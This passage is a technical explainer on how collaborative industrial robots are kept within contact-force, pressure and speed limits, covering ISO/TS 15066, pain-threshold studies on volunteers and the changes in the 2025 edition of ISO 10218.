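| Hand | 1.35 m/s | 0.15 m/s |
| Upper arm | 1.12 m/s | 0.25 m/s |
| Chest | 0.58 m/s | 0.26 m/s |
| Lower leg | 0.33 m/s | 0.15 m/s |
| Face | 0.13 m/s | 0.07 m/s |

When the hand is trapped, its speed limit drops from the highest to one of the lowest. ISO/TS 15066 sets a lower force limit for clamping but gives no separate collision model. An integrator who put the 140 N clamping limit into the ordinary formula and left the hand's mass at 0.6 kg would get 0.68 m/s, more than four times the speed limit for a trapped hand.

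Even the corrected formula can allow forces above the limit. Kirschner and colleagues drove four commercial robot arms into a fixed gauge with the stiffness of a hand. They calculated speeds of 0.28 to 0.40 m/s, which should have kept the force within the 280 N limit for impacts on a hand that could not move. All four arms exceeded the limit at the test position nearer the robot's base, with forces from 289 N to 427 N, and one also exceeded it at the position further out. The team had planned to test the speeds for a free hand too, about 1.25 m/s, but left those tests out because they expected the force to exceed the 500 N that the gauge could take.

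The two-mass model leaves out the motors, which keep pushing until the robot detects the contact and brakes. How soon it does so depends on its sensors, its detection threshold and its braking distance, and these vary with the arm's posture. Kirschner and colleagues conclude that integrators should not rely on the formula for trapped body parts. They propose looking up a starting speed on a map of forces already measured for that robot and then testing it.

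### How a robot stays within the limit

A lighter arm can move faster for the same force, but how much faster depends on which body part it hits and whether that part is clamped. Halving the 12 kg effective mass would raise the speed limit by 2% for a free hand, 33% for the chest and 41% for a clamped hand. The load counts in full toward the effective mass, so a light arm that carries a heavy part loses much of its advantage. DGUV considers large, angular and heavy workpieces unsuitable for PFL.

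Padding spreads the force over a larger area and also acts as a second spring. Covering the tool with a pad that has a spring constant of 25 N/mm lowers the combined spring constant of pad and hand to about 19 N/mm, compared with 75 N/mm for the hand alone, and doubles the permitted speed. The pad has to be thick enough to compress by 5.6 mm at 140 N without going flat, because a flat pad no longer helps. *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues, 2026) reports that the 2025 edition of ISO 10218-2 lists soft surfaces, rounded edges and larger contact areas among the ways to reduce the risk.

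Some robots detect contact with sensors that measure the torque, or turning force, at each joint. If the torque differs from what the planned movement should need, the robot has probably hit something, and a safety function triggers a protective stop. Other robots detect contact with force sensors or a touch-sensitive skin.

A stop triggered by contact usually comes too late to reduce the first peak in force. In the spring model, the force peaks about 4 ms after first contact on a free hand and about 30 ms after on a chest. A robot that takes 100 ms to react has not begun to brake by then. The speed limit, the arm's weight and the padding therefore determine the first peak, while the sensors and the stop limit how hard and how long the robot keeps pressing.

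The same timing is a problem for controllers that make an arm behave as if it were lighter. Ghanbarzadeh and Najafi designed one that allowed higher speeds within the ISO/TS 15066 limits in simulation. On a real robot, it would have only a few milliseconds to respond to a blow on the hand.

After a protective stop, a clamped person may still be stuck because the brakes hold the arm in place. DGUV requires a way for people to free themselves, such as a switch that releases the brakes. The robot can also back away on its own. *SafePR* (2025) tests this on a parallel robot, a machine in which several linked legs carry one platform and can pinch a hand between them. When the robot detected a contact, it located it and moved its legs to open the gap. In 72 collision and clamping tests, the robot released clamped objects within 300 ms, and the forces stayed within the ISO/TS 15066 limits used for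 comparison. In one clamping test, the force fell almost to zero after 100 ms and then rose again because the first release was incomplete.

### Measuring a contact

Integrators check the calculated speed by letting the robot hit or squeeze a gauge. The gauge has a spring as stiff as the relevant body part, a rubbery pad in place of soft tissue, and a force sensor. A thin film on the surface records how the pressure varies across the contact area. DGUV recommends taking at least 1,000 readings a second to avoid missing a short peak. During the test, the integrator has to switch off any force or speed limit that is not a safety function, or assume the worst case, because such a limit might fail when someone needs it.

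To test for clamping, the integrator fixes the gauge where a hand could get trapped. The sustained force has to stay below the clamping limit, and any brief peak at the start below the impact limit. With sharp-edged tools, the pressure usually determines the result.

Free impacts are harder to reproduce, because a fixed gauge doesn't recoil as a hand would. In the spring model, a fixed gauge would read almost 1,300 N when the 12 kg robot hit it at 1.35 m/s, while a free hand would experience 280 N. The measurement specification ISO/PAS 5672 (ISO, 2023) allows the integrator either to use a gauge with a moveable measuring unit or to use a fixed one and convert the result.

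*Conversion Table for Biomechanical Limit Values* (2022), from IFA, the research institute of the German accident insurers, gives the example of an integrator who has found that a robot could hit workers' hands and arms. The integrator reduces the robot's speed, sets it to detect contacts at 50 N, and tests it with two padded gauges. The readings may not exceed 250 N and 205 N/cm² on the stiffer gauge, which represents the back of the hand, or 150 N and 145 N/cm² on the softer one, which represents the arm. If a reading is too high, the integrator can lower the monitored speed and measure again until every value is within its limit. These limits come from newer experiments than the limits in ISO/TS 15066 do.

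IFA recommends testing with at least one hard and one soft gauge, since a robot's control system can react differently to each. It also warns that many installations exceed the limits unnecessarily because their safety parameters are set incorrectly.

Kirschner and colleagues needed about 50 minutes to find a compliant speed for one contact point and one body part, without measuring pressure. They estimate more than five hours for three contact points and two body parts, and the integrator has to repeat the work whenever the cell changes. Hartmann and colleagues report that the 2025 edition of ISO 10218-2 makes such measurements mandatory. They hope that simulation will eventually reduce the number of tests, because the integrator has to rely on experience to choose the critical points.

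### Limiting the energy directly

The speed limit comes from a limit on energy, so a controller could also limit the energy directly. Benzi and colleagues do this with an "energy tank", a running total of available energy kept by the control software. The software subtracts the energy the motors supply when they speed up the arm, and adds energy back when they slow it down. If a command would take the total below a set minimum, the software reduces the force just enough to prevent this, without changing the force's direction. Engineers use the term "safety filter" for a separate program that checks each command in this way and changes any that would break a limit.

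In a simulation with a KUKA arm, the account started at 5.0 J. While the chest was the nearest body part, the minimum balance was 3.4 J, so the arm could have at most 1.6 J of kinetic energy. When the shoulders became nearest, the software lowered the minimum to 2.5 J, so the arm could have up to 2.5 J. A person who pushes the arm also gives it energy. The software deducts this energy from the account too, and brakes the arm if the account doesn't hold enough. The method's main advantage is that it doesn't need an estimate of the robot's effective mass.

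However, *Physical Human-Robot Interaction* points out that limiting the arm's total kinetic energy to what the tissue can absorb amounts to assuming that the body part can't move. For the 12 kg robot, this would lower the speed limit from 0.58 m/s to 0.51 m/s near a chest, and from 1.35 m/s to 0.30 m/s near a free hand. The review also notes that an arm within its energy limit can still make a dangerous movement if it releases the energy very quickly, so some controllers limit power as well. Neither limit accounts for contact area, so a sharp tool would still need a separate check on pressure.

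## Where did the force limits come from, and are they set in the right place?

If the force limit for a body part is twice as high as it should be, so is the robot's speed limit near that part. ISO/TS 15066 took its pressure limits for clamping from an experiment on volunteers in Mainz and its force limits from an older survey of the literature. Results from later experiments match some of these limits but contradict many others.

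### The Mainz experiment

DGUV's *Human mechanical strain limits (pain thresholds)* (2015) describes how researchers at Johannes Gutenberg University in Mainz measured when pressure becomes painful. They held a volunteer in position on a testing bench and pressed a small, square plunger with rounded edges against one of 29 points on the body. The force rose at an almost constant rate until the volunteer pushed a button to signal pain. The equipment recorded the total force and how the pressure varied across the plunger.

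DGUV's *Experimental assessment of pain thresholds in major parts of the human body* reports tests on 100 healthy adults aged 18 to 66, including 57 men and 40 metal workers. The team measured each point in three rounds and found that people differed widely. The table gives the peak pressure, in N/cm², at which they first felt pain.

| Point on the body | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile | Limit in ISO/TS 15066 |
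|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chewing muscle | 34 | 66 | 182 | 110 |
| Pad of the index finger | 84 | 185 | 341 | 270 |

Behrens and Pliske explain that the committee set the limit for each of these spreads at the third quartile, the value that three quarters of the measured thresholds fall below. Three out of four people would therefore already feel slight pain at the limit. The limits are usually described as "the onset of pain", which can mislead readers into thinking that a robot that stays within them does not hurt anyone.

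Clamping people up to their pain threshold very rarely injured anyone in the experiment. The researchers counted 16 small bruises in 12,047 measurements. Ten people had them, on the pelvis, upper leg or calf, and only from the second round onwards. DGUV concludes that the pain thresholds are a safe limit for clamping healthy people, but warns that the results don't readily transfer to people who are ill.

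### The numbers from the literature

The force limits for the face, back and thigh in ISO/TS 15066 are the provisional ones that BGIA published in 2009, based on its literature survey. *Physical Human-Robot Interaction* describes the BGIA figures as force levels with a low risk of minor injury. Most of the impact limits are the clamping limits doubled.

Each point on the body has up to four limits, covering force and pressure in both clamping and impact. The Mainz experiment directly supplied only one of them. Behrens and Pliske say most of the values were provisional because no complete and verified set existed when ISO published the document.

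It isn't clear what kind of harm the force limits represent. Behrens and Pliske treat every limit on the list as the onset of pain, while *Evaluation of force pain thresholds to ensure collision safety*, a Korean study of impacts, relates the force limits to the onset of injury. The origin of the numbers supports the injury interpretation.

### New measurements in Germany and Korea

The Fraunhofer IFF, a research institute in Magdeburg, ran three studies between 2015 and 2019 to replace the provisional values. Behrens and Pliske report about 29,000 results from 112 people. For clamping, the team used the same type of device as in Mainz, driven by a hand crank. For impacts, it used a pendulum weighing about 6 kg or 16 kg that swung at up to 1.25 m/s.

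The supervisor released the pendulum from a slightly greater height each time until the volunteer said "stop". The pain threshold had to lie between the last painless blow and the first painful one, so the team used the midpoint. Volunteers wore sleep masks and listened to nature sounds on headphones, because people who know a blow is coming tense their muscles.

The team used an aluminium block with rounded edges to find pressure limits and a soft, 30 mm wide foam disc to find force limits. Behrens and Pliske explain that both limits matter because signals from the pain nerves converge in the spinal cord, which passes them on only if their sum is large enough. A few strong signals from under a hard edge can reach that level, and so can many weak ones from under a broad surface.

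Han, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Assessment of Pain Onset and Maximum Bearable Pain Thresholds*, tested clamping on 40 South Korean men aged 20 to 29, at the same 29 points. They continued past the onset of pain until each man could bear no more. Their results and Fraunhofer's are third quartiles, like the Mainz limits. The table compares the clamping forces, in newtons.

| Point on the body | ISO/TS 15066 limit | Pain onset, Fraunhofer | Pain onset, Korea | Maximum bearable pain, Korea |
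|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chewing muscle | 65 | 50 | 36 | 110 |
| Shoulder joint | 210 | 70 | 45 | 255 |
| Breastbone | 140 | 90 | 50 | 246 |
| Abdomen | 110 | 60 | 37 | 149 |
| Pelvic bone | 180 | 100 | 67 | 178 |
| Back of the hand (non-dominant) | 140 | 140 | 96 | 460 |
| Thigh | 220 | 160 | 87 | 261 |
| Shin | 130 | 150 | 94 | 384 |

The hand limit is close to Fraunhofer's measurement, and the shin limit is slightly cautious. The trunk limits are well above the onset of pain, and the shoulder limit is three times the onset even by Fraunhofer's figures. A robot could stay within the pelvis limit and still press harder than three quarters of the Korean men could bear.

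The impact limits show a similar pattern. Fraunhofer's data support 250 N for the back of the non-dominant hand but only 110 N for the breastbone, while ISO allows 280 N for both. For the 12 kg robot in the earlier example, the lower breastbone limit would reduce the permitted speed near a chest from 0.58 m/s to 0.23 m/s. The general rule of doubling the clamping limit to get the impact limit also fits Fraunhofer's results poorly, because the ratio of impact force to clamping force ranged from 1.1 at the temple to 2.8 at the end joint of the dominant forefinger.

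The Korean impact study tested the upper arms and thighs of 37 men aged 19 to 32 with a pendulum of about 13 kg. The blows started at 0.8 m/s and could rise to 2 m/s. Unlike Fraunhofer, the team did not strap the limbs in place. It used two aluminium shapes, a wedge with a rounded edge and a cylinder, and the wedge usually caused pain at a lower force. The skin reddened in two cases, but nobody bruised. The resulting limits were higher than Fraunhofer's but lower than ISO's. The study suggests that the difference from Fraunhofer came partly from the larger contact area, which spread the force.

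### A dispute over the Mainz pressures

Fraunhofer also repeated the Mainz clamping test on a control group of 11 people. The forces were similar to those in Mainz, but the pressures were much lower wherever soft tissue covers the bone. The third-quartile pressure for the palm of the non-dominant hand was 70 N/cm², compared with the Mainz limit of 260 N/cm². For the abdomen, it was 40 N/cm² compared with 140 N/cm². On the shin, where there is little soft tissue, the pressures from the two studies were nearly the same.

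The two teams probably measured or processed the pressure differently. If the volunteers in Mainz had simply been tougher, the forces should have differed as well. Fraunhofer's sensor film didn't cover the whole face of the block, so the team had to estimate the missing pressure values. Eleven people is also a small group.

Still, two other comparisons support the lower numbers. Han and colleagues found pressures of 88 N/cm² for the palm and 39 N/cm² for the abdomen. The Mainz values, if right, would also mean that the abdomen can bear 140 N/cm² of slow clamping but only 50 N/cm² in Fraunhofer's brief impacts, even though people normally tolerate more pressure when it is brief. Behrens and Pliske don't believe that the Mainz pressures are real pain thresholds, and they recommended their own values for future standards.

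The difference matters most for tools with edges. An edge with an area of 0.2 cm² may clamp a palm with 52 N under the present limit, but only 14 N under Fraunhofer's.

The 2025 edition of ISO 10218-2 nevertheless kept the old values, for pressure and force alike.

### Should the limit be pain or injury?

Pain comes before injury, so a limit near the onset of pain leaves a safety margin. Researchers can also measure pain onset ethically, because the volunteer decides when to stop. Data on slight injuries are much harder to get. *Physical Human-Robot Interaction* notes that most injury thresholds come from dead bodies, crash-test dummies and reconstructed accidents, none of which reliably shows when a living person begins to bruise.

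Kirschner and colleagues object that pain thresholds don't show how severe an injury could be, which a risk assessment must take into account. Pain is also subjective, and the Mainz results for a single point differed by a factor of three to five between the 10th and 90th percentiles. Injury thresholds vary less from person to person because they are based on visible damage.

Han and colleagues object that the limits reduce productivity. Even at the maximum bearable pain, only a few volunteers had minor bruises, and a specialist judged that nobody needed hospital treatment. One or two days later, some points were still sore when pressed, mostly the base of the neck and the breastbone. The team therefore proposes limits based on the maximum bearable pain, which would let robots move faster.

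That would be a lot to expect of workers. The volunteers knew what was coming and could stop it at any moment, whereas a worker whose arm gets trapped has no such control. Most of the present force limits are also already well above the onset of pain, though below the maximum a person can bear, while the productivity argument assumes they are set at the onset. If ISO adopted Fraunhofer's values, many robots would have to slow down. But while the present force limits may be a reasonable compromise for a rare accident, they are hard to defend for contact that happens every day.

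Some researchers are collecting injury data from pig feet as a substitute for human hands. *Towards Unconstrained Collision Injury Protection Data Sets* (2024) reports tests in which the struck foot was free to recoil, because limits from clamped tissue may be too cautious for a free hand. *Energy-Based Injury Protection Database* (2026) extends this work to wedges, edges and thin sheets, with five robot masses and three speeds. It criticises current testing for allowing no pain and for assuming a fixed contact area, such as 1 cm². Tests on pig feet can show when skin breaks, but Han and colleagues point out that they can't show how a conscious person would react. A committee that used injury data would also have to decide how much injury to accept.

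### How heavy is the robot?

ISO/TS 15066 estimates a robot's effective mass as the load plus half the mass of the moving parts. This estimate is the same for every posture and direction, but a real arm's effective mass varies with both. A sideways push on the tip of an outstretched arm meets little resistance because the joints turn, while a push along the arm towards its base meets much more.

Kirschner, Haddadin and their colleagues call the rule simplified and inaccurate, and prefer a formula that uses the arm's current posture:

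m = 1/(uᵀ Λ⁻¹ u)

Here u is the direction of the impact, and Λ⁻¹ is a matrix that describes how readily the contact point accelerates when pushed. An engineer calculates the matrix from the joint angles and the masses of the arm's parts, so the method needs a good model of the robot. Manufacturers don't always publish one. Kirschner and colleagues tested four robots and found reliable manufacturer's data on joint masses for only one.

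Most critics say that ISO's rule makes robots too slow. Benzi and colleagues write that it can greatly overestimate the effective mass. *Physical Human-Robot Interaction* cites earlier experiments by Kirschner's group that found the same, but adds that in some postures the rule underestimates the mass and so allows too high a speed.

Tests by Kirschner and colleagues complicate the case for replacing ISO's rule for effective mass with the posture formula. For an arm made by Franka Emika, ISO's rule gave an effective mass of 5.54 kg and the posture formula gave 2.9 kg. Using the lower mass raised the calculated speed for a trapped hand from 0.40 m/s to 0.55 m/s. At 0.40 m/s, the gauge measured 289 N at one position and 228 N at the other, compared with a limit of 280 N. At 0.55 m/s, it measured 413 N and 347 N, both above the limit.

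The more accurate mass led to a more dangerous speed because ISO's overestimate of the mass had partly compensated for the push of the motors, which the collision model ignores. For a free hand, correcting the mass would raise the permitted speed by only about 4%.

Kirschner and colleagues also tested contacts with a clamped back. The forces were more than 100 N below the 420 N limit, so they concluded that the model was far too cautious for this case. That conclusion is doubtful, because the speeds they list for the clamped back are the same as those for the clamped hand. With the back's own limit and stiffness, the formula would have allowed the Franka arm about 0.95 m/s instead of 0.40 m/s, so the low forces probably resulted from the low speed.

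More recently, *Adaptive Collision Sensitivity for Efficient and Safe Human-Robot Collaboration* (2024) compared estimated forces with measurements from 60 real impacts on a certified gauge, all at 0.4 m/s. The average measured force was 98 N, below both the estimates and the clamping limit of 140 N. But the forces varied by about 44 N either way, so some contacts may have exceeded the limit. These results came from a different robot and a different way of estimating force, so they don't settle whether ISO's formula is safe.

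### Five readings of one contact

Two competent integrators can arrive at different permitted speeds for a robot even when they agree on the limits and masses. For example, if a robot traps a hand only briefly, the contact could count as either clamping or an impact under ISO/TS 15066. Kirschner and colleagues identified five ways of assessing this case, which the table applies to the Franka arm.

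| How the integrator treats the contact | Force limit | Permitted speed | Measured force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impact, with the mass of a free hand | 280 N | 1.29 m/s | Not tested; expected to exceed 500 N |
| Impact on an immovable hand, with ISO's robot mass | 280 N | 0.40 m/s | 289 N and 228 N |
| Impact on an immovable hand, with the posture formula | 280 N | 0.55 m/s | 413 N and 347 N |
| Impact, with the speed found by measurement | 280 N | About 0.4 m/s | Within the limit |
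| Clamping, with the speed found by measurement | 140 N | About 0.2 m/s | Within the limit |

The last two speeds are estimates, scaled from the 289 N reading by assuming that force rises in proportion to speed. The highest permitted speed is more than six times the lowest, for the same robot and the same hand. An integrator who chose the first reading could believe the cell complied even though the arm could hit a trapped hand with nearly twice the permitted force, or more.

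Kirschner and colleagues propose separate terms for the two questions the standard mixes up. "Constrained" and "unconstrained" would describe whether the body part can move away, and "dynamic" and "quasi-static" would describe the brief peak in force and the steady pressure after it. A 2020 draft of the new ISO 10218-2 moved the conflicting definitions into footnotes and added guidance on measurement. Kirschner's group considered these changes an improvement but not a solution.

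### People and contacts outside the tests

All the volunteers were healthy. The Korean trials excluded people with conditions such as diabetes and hypertension, which are common among older workers. Fraunhofer's doctors turned away anyone whose condition might cause complications or distort the results. The Korean trials included no women. The impact study recruited only men because too few women applied.

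Men in the Mainz study had higher pain thresholds than women, so a limit based mainly on men will be too high for many women. Metal workers in that study also had higher thresholds than other participants, but the Fraunhofer study found no significant difference between industrial workers and others. Given these mixed results, the idea that industrial work hardens people to pain is a poor argument for a higher limit.

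The head is among the most sensitive parts of the body, but ISO/TS 15066 allows a clamping force of 130 N on the temple, well above the pain thresholds of 70 N in Fraunhofer's tests and 52 N in the Korean ones. The tests on the head covered only the forehead, temple and chewing muscle, so there is no threshold for the nose, teeth or eyes. Fraunhofer's doctors ruled out tests on the neck muscle because nerves that control vital functions run close to it and a volunteer might lose consciousness and fall. The team estimated the limit for the neck muscle from the chewing muscle.

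These trials also did not measure what happens when a robot bumps the same worker in the same place every day for months. The pendulum hit the same spot repeatedly, but each series ended at the first pain or, in the Korean impact study, also if a sensation lasted more than 15 minutes. The bruises in Mainz appeared only from the second round onwards, which suggests that the effects of repeated loads may accumulate. An integrator who expects frequent contact should therefore aim for forces below the limit.

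### What made a numerical limit possible

These limits have faults, but they rest on measurements that other researchers could repeat and correct. A sensor can record how hard a machine presses on a person, who can say when it starts to hurt. No comparable body of data exists yet for supervising AI systems.

People were also willing to take part because they could stop the test at any time and the worst likely result was a bruise. An insurer covered Fraunhofer's volunteers and had no claims to settle in almost five years. The doctors refused to allow the test on the neck, where a mistake could have done lasting harm, so Fraunhofer could offer only an estimate there.

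## What did the 2025 revision change, and how much stopping remains?

When ISO revised ISO 10218 in February 2025, it kept the disputed force limits as guidance but made the separation formula binding and added many new requirements. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements — Part 1* (2025) covers the robot itself, and *Robotics — Safety requirements — Part 2* (2025) covers the finished installation, for which the integrator is responsible. Part 2 now includes most of ISO/TS 15066, so integrators no longer have to combine a standard with a separate specification.

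According to ANSI, the American National Standards Institute, Part 1 grew from 50 pages to 95 and Part 2 from 72 to 223. Nelson Shea (2025), in *Warning! Explicit Content*, explains that the new edition states outright many things that careful readers could already infer from the 2011 edition. She works for Universal Robots and chaired the ISO group behind ISO/TS 15066. In one of her examples, about lifting, the 2011 edition gave no safety factor for the loads on a moving arm, although no robot could have worked without some margin. Hartmann and colleagues compared the two editions clause by clause and report that the new one sets a factor of 1.25 for static tests and 1.1 for dynamic ones.

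The European Commission officially cited both parts under the Machinery Directive on 7 September 2026, in *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2015*. A new Machinery Regulation replaces that directive on 20 January 2027. In October 2026, IBF Solutions expected the first list of standards under the regulation before the end of the year, possibly with restrictions (*New Machinery Regulation*). The United States has adopted both parts in full as R15.06-2025, which ANSI sells in place of the 2012 edition. Canada's standards association was preparing to publish the same text under the designation Z434, according to van der Hoeven (2025) in *ANSI and A3 publish revised R15.06 industrial robot safety standard*.

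### Why ISO dropped the term "collaborative robot"

Neither part uses the term "collaborative robot". ISO explains that only an application can be developed, verified and validated as collaborative. An application includes the robot, its tool, the workpiece, the program and any other machinery the task needs. The 12 kg arm in the earlier example could hit a free hand at 1.35 m/s with a blunt tool but at only 0.37 m/s with a narrow metal edge. The manufacturer can't know which tool a customer will attach, so it can't guarantee on a label that people may safely work beside the arm.

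The size of the load doesn't indicate how dangerous a robot is either. ISO contrasts a robot handling a small, hot metal bolt with one handling a large box of paper tissues.

Otto Görnemann of the sensor maker SICK discusses the final drafts in *Revision of EN ISO 10218, Safety requirements for industrial robots*, published by KAN, the German commission that represents occupational safety in standards work. He writes that experts agree there is no "collaborative robot" or "collaborative mode", and certainly no collaborative speed. The earlier calculations support him on speed, since the limit for the same arm ranged from 0.07 m/s for a clamped face to 1.35 m/s for a free hand.

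The change gives the integrator more of the work. Hartmann and colleagues count 22 kinds of task, including software integration, reinstallation and disposal, that the risk assessment must now consider, up from 10. The integrator must also specifically assess contact with the face and head. Nelson Shea warns that many factories buy equipment and assemble it themselves without realising that Part 2 applies to them.

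Part 2 covers only workplaces where the public is not allowed and the people near the robot are working adults, so it doesn't permit using the same force limits in a shop or a home.

### A binding formula and advisory force limits

An annex to an ISO standard is either normative, which means that anyone who claims to meet the standard has to follow it, or informative, which means that it offers guidance. Five annexes to Part 2 matter most here.

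| Annex | Subject | Status |
|---|---|---|
| C | Required reliability of each safety function | Binding |
| F | Comparison of stop functions | Advisory |
| L | Separation distance for speed and separation monitoring (SSM) | Binding |
| M | Force and pressure limits for contact | Advisory |
| N | Validation of power and force limiting (PFL) | Advisory |

An integrator who uses SSM therefore has to calculate the distance as Annex L prescribes. PFL allows more freedom, though less than the word "advisory" suggests, because the main text still requires the integrator to keep contacts within biomechanical limits and to validate that they have done so. Hartmann and colleagues describe this requirement as a duty to measure force and pressure. Annex M supplies numbers for this, and Annex N describes how to measure.

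The integrator must have a limit for each contact and show that the robot stays within it, but the figures in Annex M are only a recommendation. An integrator who finds 280 N too much for a blow to the breastbone could use Fraunhofer's 110 N instead and still meet the standard. A higher figure, such as the most that the Korean volunteers could bear, would presumably be much harder to justify, because an assessor would ask why the robot should press harder than ISO recommends. Most integrators will probably use the table as it stands. Hartmann and colleagues call it an essential reference for setting the safety functions, even though it isn't mandatory.

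This division fits the evidence. The separation formula is arithmetic with times, speeds and distances, and nobody seriously disputes it. Later experiments have contradicted many of the force limits, so making them binding would have required compliance with numbers that ISO may have to correct.

The integrator must also record more in the instruction handbook. For PFL, the handbook must state the effective masses, contact areas and biomechanical limits. For SSM, it must state the stopping distances and the number of people the system allows for. Another engineer can now see which masses and limits the integrator assumed and redo the calculation. But these records won't settle whether a briefly trapped hand counts as clamped, and the answer could change the permitted speed more than sixfold.

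### Limits on speed and on the stop itself

The 2011 edition required only a few safety functions, and Nelson Shea counts more than 20 in the 2025 edition. Several of them enforce continuous limits.

Part 2 distinguishes two kinds of speed limit. Reduced speed is at most 250 mm/s, the old limit for a robot with a programmer inside its fence. The integrator sets the monitored speed to suit the task, and it can be higher. A robot allowed to bump a worker's chest at up to 580 mm/s needs a monitored speed, because the reduced speed would slow it unnecessarily.

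Before the 2025 revision, the 250 mm/s limit did not always need safety-grade monitoring. Reduced speed is now a mandatory safety function with a default of PL d, according to IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots* by Matthias Umbreit, a member of the ISO robotics committee.

Part 1 also provides for limits on stopping time and stopping distance. A robot with this function keeps its speed low enough to stop within the set time or distance, whatever it is carrying. This makes the separation distance more dependable, because the formula's accuracy depends on the stopping time that the integrator enters.

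The arm in the separation example brakes at 3.33 m/s². If the integrator limits its stopping time to 0.15 s, the arm may move at no more than 0.5 m/s, and the protective separation distance is 0.69 m. If the arm then picks up a heavier part, it might brake at only 2.5 m/s². Without the limit, it would continue at 0.5 m/s and need 0.78 m, so a person 0.69 m away would be too close. With the limit, the arm slows to 0.38 m/s to keep its stopping time at 0.15 s, and 0.69 m is still enough.

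If a robot lacks these functions, its manufacturer has to measure how long the robot takes to stop and how far it travels while stopping. Hartmann and colleagues report that the measurements now cover 33%, 66% and 100% of the maximum speed, load and extension, and include category 2 stops, after which the drives stay powered.

### Protecting the settings

A continuous limit is a number stored in a controller, so someone can disable it by changing that number. Disabling a fence takes tools and leaves visible damage. Both parts therefore set rules for how people enter and change safety settings.

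One method is a checksum, a short code that the controller calculates from all the settings. Changing a speed limit from 0.5 to 5 m/s changes the code. An inspector can compare the current code with the one recorded when the integrator validated the cell, and investigate if they differ.

The new edition also requires an assessment of cyber threats, which the 2011 edition did not mention. If unauthorised access could create a safety risk, the manufacturer and integrator must protect the controls. KAN reports that experts generally consider Security Level 2 of the industrial standard IEC 62443 adequate for functions such as starting, stopping and changing safety settings. That level covers deliberate attacks by people with simple means and ordinary skills, so it might not stop a determined and well-equipped attacker.

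Messages between devices also need protection. Hartmann and colleagues list countermeasures against corrupted messages, late messages, and other messages mistaken for safety messages. Late messages matter a great deal in SSM because any delay lengthens the separation distance.

### Robots too weak to need strict controls

Part 1 divides robots into two classes. A Class I robot has moving parts that weigh no more than 10 kg in total, exerts no more than 50 N and moves no faster than 250 mm/s. A robot that exceeds any of these limits is in Class II, and IBF Solutions expects the vast majority of robots to be in that class.

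The safety functions of a Class I robot usually have to meet only PL b, while those of a Class II robot have to meet PL d. PL b allows up to a one in a hundred thousand chance of dangerous failure per hour, ten times the PL d limit. The Class I requirement is lower because a weak robot can do little harm even if its controls fail. Before the 2025 revision, a very small arm needed the same grade of control system as one that lifts car bodies, unless a risk assessment justified something else.

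The thresholds are low enough to make this plausible. At 250 mm/s, 10 kg of moving parts carry 0.31 J, less than the 0.52 J that a free hand absorbs at its impact limit. A force of 50 N is also below the lowest clamping limit in the ISO table, 65 N for the face.

But the class describes the robot before anyone attaches a tool, so an integrator using a Class I robot still has to assess the whole application. If the robot pressed a metal edge with an area of 0.2 cm² against a trapped hand with 50 N, the pressure would be 250 N/cm², above the lowest limit of 190 N/cm² for the back of the hand. The force could also hurt, since three quarters of the Korean volunteers already felt pain at 37 N on the abdomen.

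### Have the standards moved from stopping to limiting?

Hartmann and colleagues interpret the new vocabulary as a "potential transition from physical stops to software-monitored limits". The list of methods for collaborative applications seems to confirm this. The 2011 edition had four, including the safety-rated monitored stop, in which the robot stands still while a person is in its workspace. Both parts of the new edition list three: hand-guided control, SSM and PFL. All three allow the robot to move while a person is close by. One table by Hartmann and colleagues still refers to four methods, but the contents pages of the standard list only three.

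The term "cell" has also broadened. Nelson Shea points out that a robot cell does not need fences, and that an integrator can protect people with scanners, light curtains or the robot's own safety functions.

The monitored stop left the list for a different reason. Görnemann explains in KAN that many applications without collaboration also need it, to prevent a robot from starting unexpectedly. A technician who reaches into a fenced cell to free a jammed part relies on the arm staying still, just as a worker at a shared bench does. The function now has its own clause in each part, under the name "monitored-standstill", and any robot application can use it, collaborative or not.

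The new edition keeps the other stops and adds a normal stop for everyday use, such as at the end of a shift. It must halt the machine safely, for instance without dropping its load. IBF Solutions explains that the normal stop should also discourage people from misusing the emergency stop. That matters for reliability because DGUV assumed roughly one press a day in its failure rate for the emergency-stop button.

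IBF Solutions also gives the default reliability for some of the safety functions in Part 2.

| Safety function | Required? | Intended result | Default level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency stop | Always | All hazardous functions cease | PL c |
| Protective stop | Always | The hazardous functions that the safeguard controls cease | PL d |
| Enabling function | Under certain conditions | Protective stop | PL d |
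| Reduced speed | Always | Speed stays at or below the set value, at most 250 mm/s | PL d |

The speed limit has a stricter default than the emergency stop, probably because the emergency stop is a backup. It works only if someone notices the danger and reaches the button in time, so the design can't depend on it. The protective stop, which works automatically, has the same default as the speed limit, so the defaults are weak evidence that limits have overtaken stops. Designers may depart from these defaults if they carry out a fuller risk assessment, using risk factors and thresholds that the standard prescribes.

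### What happens when a robot breaks a limit

The enabling switch in the table shows how a limit and a stop work together. A worker guiding an arm by hand can move it freely at a limited speed, but letting go of the switch triggers a protective stop.

SSM depends even more on stopping, because the protective separation distance is the room a robot needs to stop. A speed limit calculated from that distance protects people only if the robot's brakes work.

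The table is less explicit about reduced speed, because it gives only the result the function should achieve. If a fault makes the arm exceed its speed limit, the program controlling its speed has already failed, and a command to slow down may not work. The safety controller therefore normally stops the arm, as KANBrief described in 2010.

A stop is a practical fallback because it requires little information. To keep moving safely under SSM, the controller needs data on where the person is, how far away the arm is and how quickly the arm can brake. If the sensor fails, the controller loses track of the person's position but can still stop the arm. This works for an arm bolted to the floor, but not for a robot that has to keep moving to balance.

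Power and force limiting (PFL) depends on stopping less than the other methods do. A typical robot can't react before the force of a contact first peaks, so stopping matters mainly when the robot has trapped someone. A Class I robot depends on stopping less still, because its low weight and force provide much of the protection even when its controls fail.

For ordinary work near people, standards have therefore moved from stopping robots to limiting them. A robot that would once have halted when a person approached may now slow down or touch them gently. But most of this change happened before 2025. The 2011 edition already allowed SSM and PFL, and ISO/TS 15066 supplied the calculations in 2016. The 2025 edition made the separation formula binding, required integrators to validate contact forces, and tightened control over the settings.

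The new requirements may lead some sites to put their robots back behind fences. Hartmann and colleagues expect the measurements and paperwork to raise engineering costs, which they suggest could slow the spread of collaborative robots where people don't strictly need to share the space. For faster work, they think SSM or traditional separation will often be better than PFL.

The claim is wrong for faults and broken limits. The new edition has more rules about stopping than the old one, including rules on the normal stop and on limits to stopping time and distance. Every cell must have an emergency stop and a protective stop to meet the standard, no matter how carefully the integrator has limited the robot's speed and force. A fenced cell can meet it without using any of the three collaborative methods.

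## Do these limits make shared work safer or more productive?

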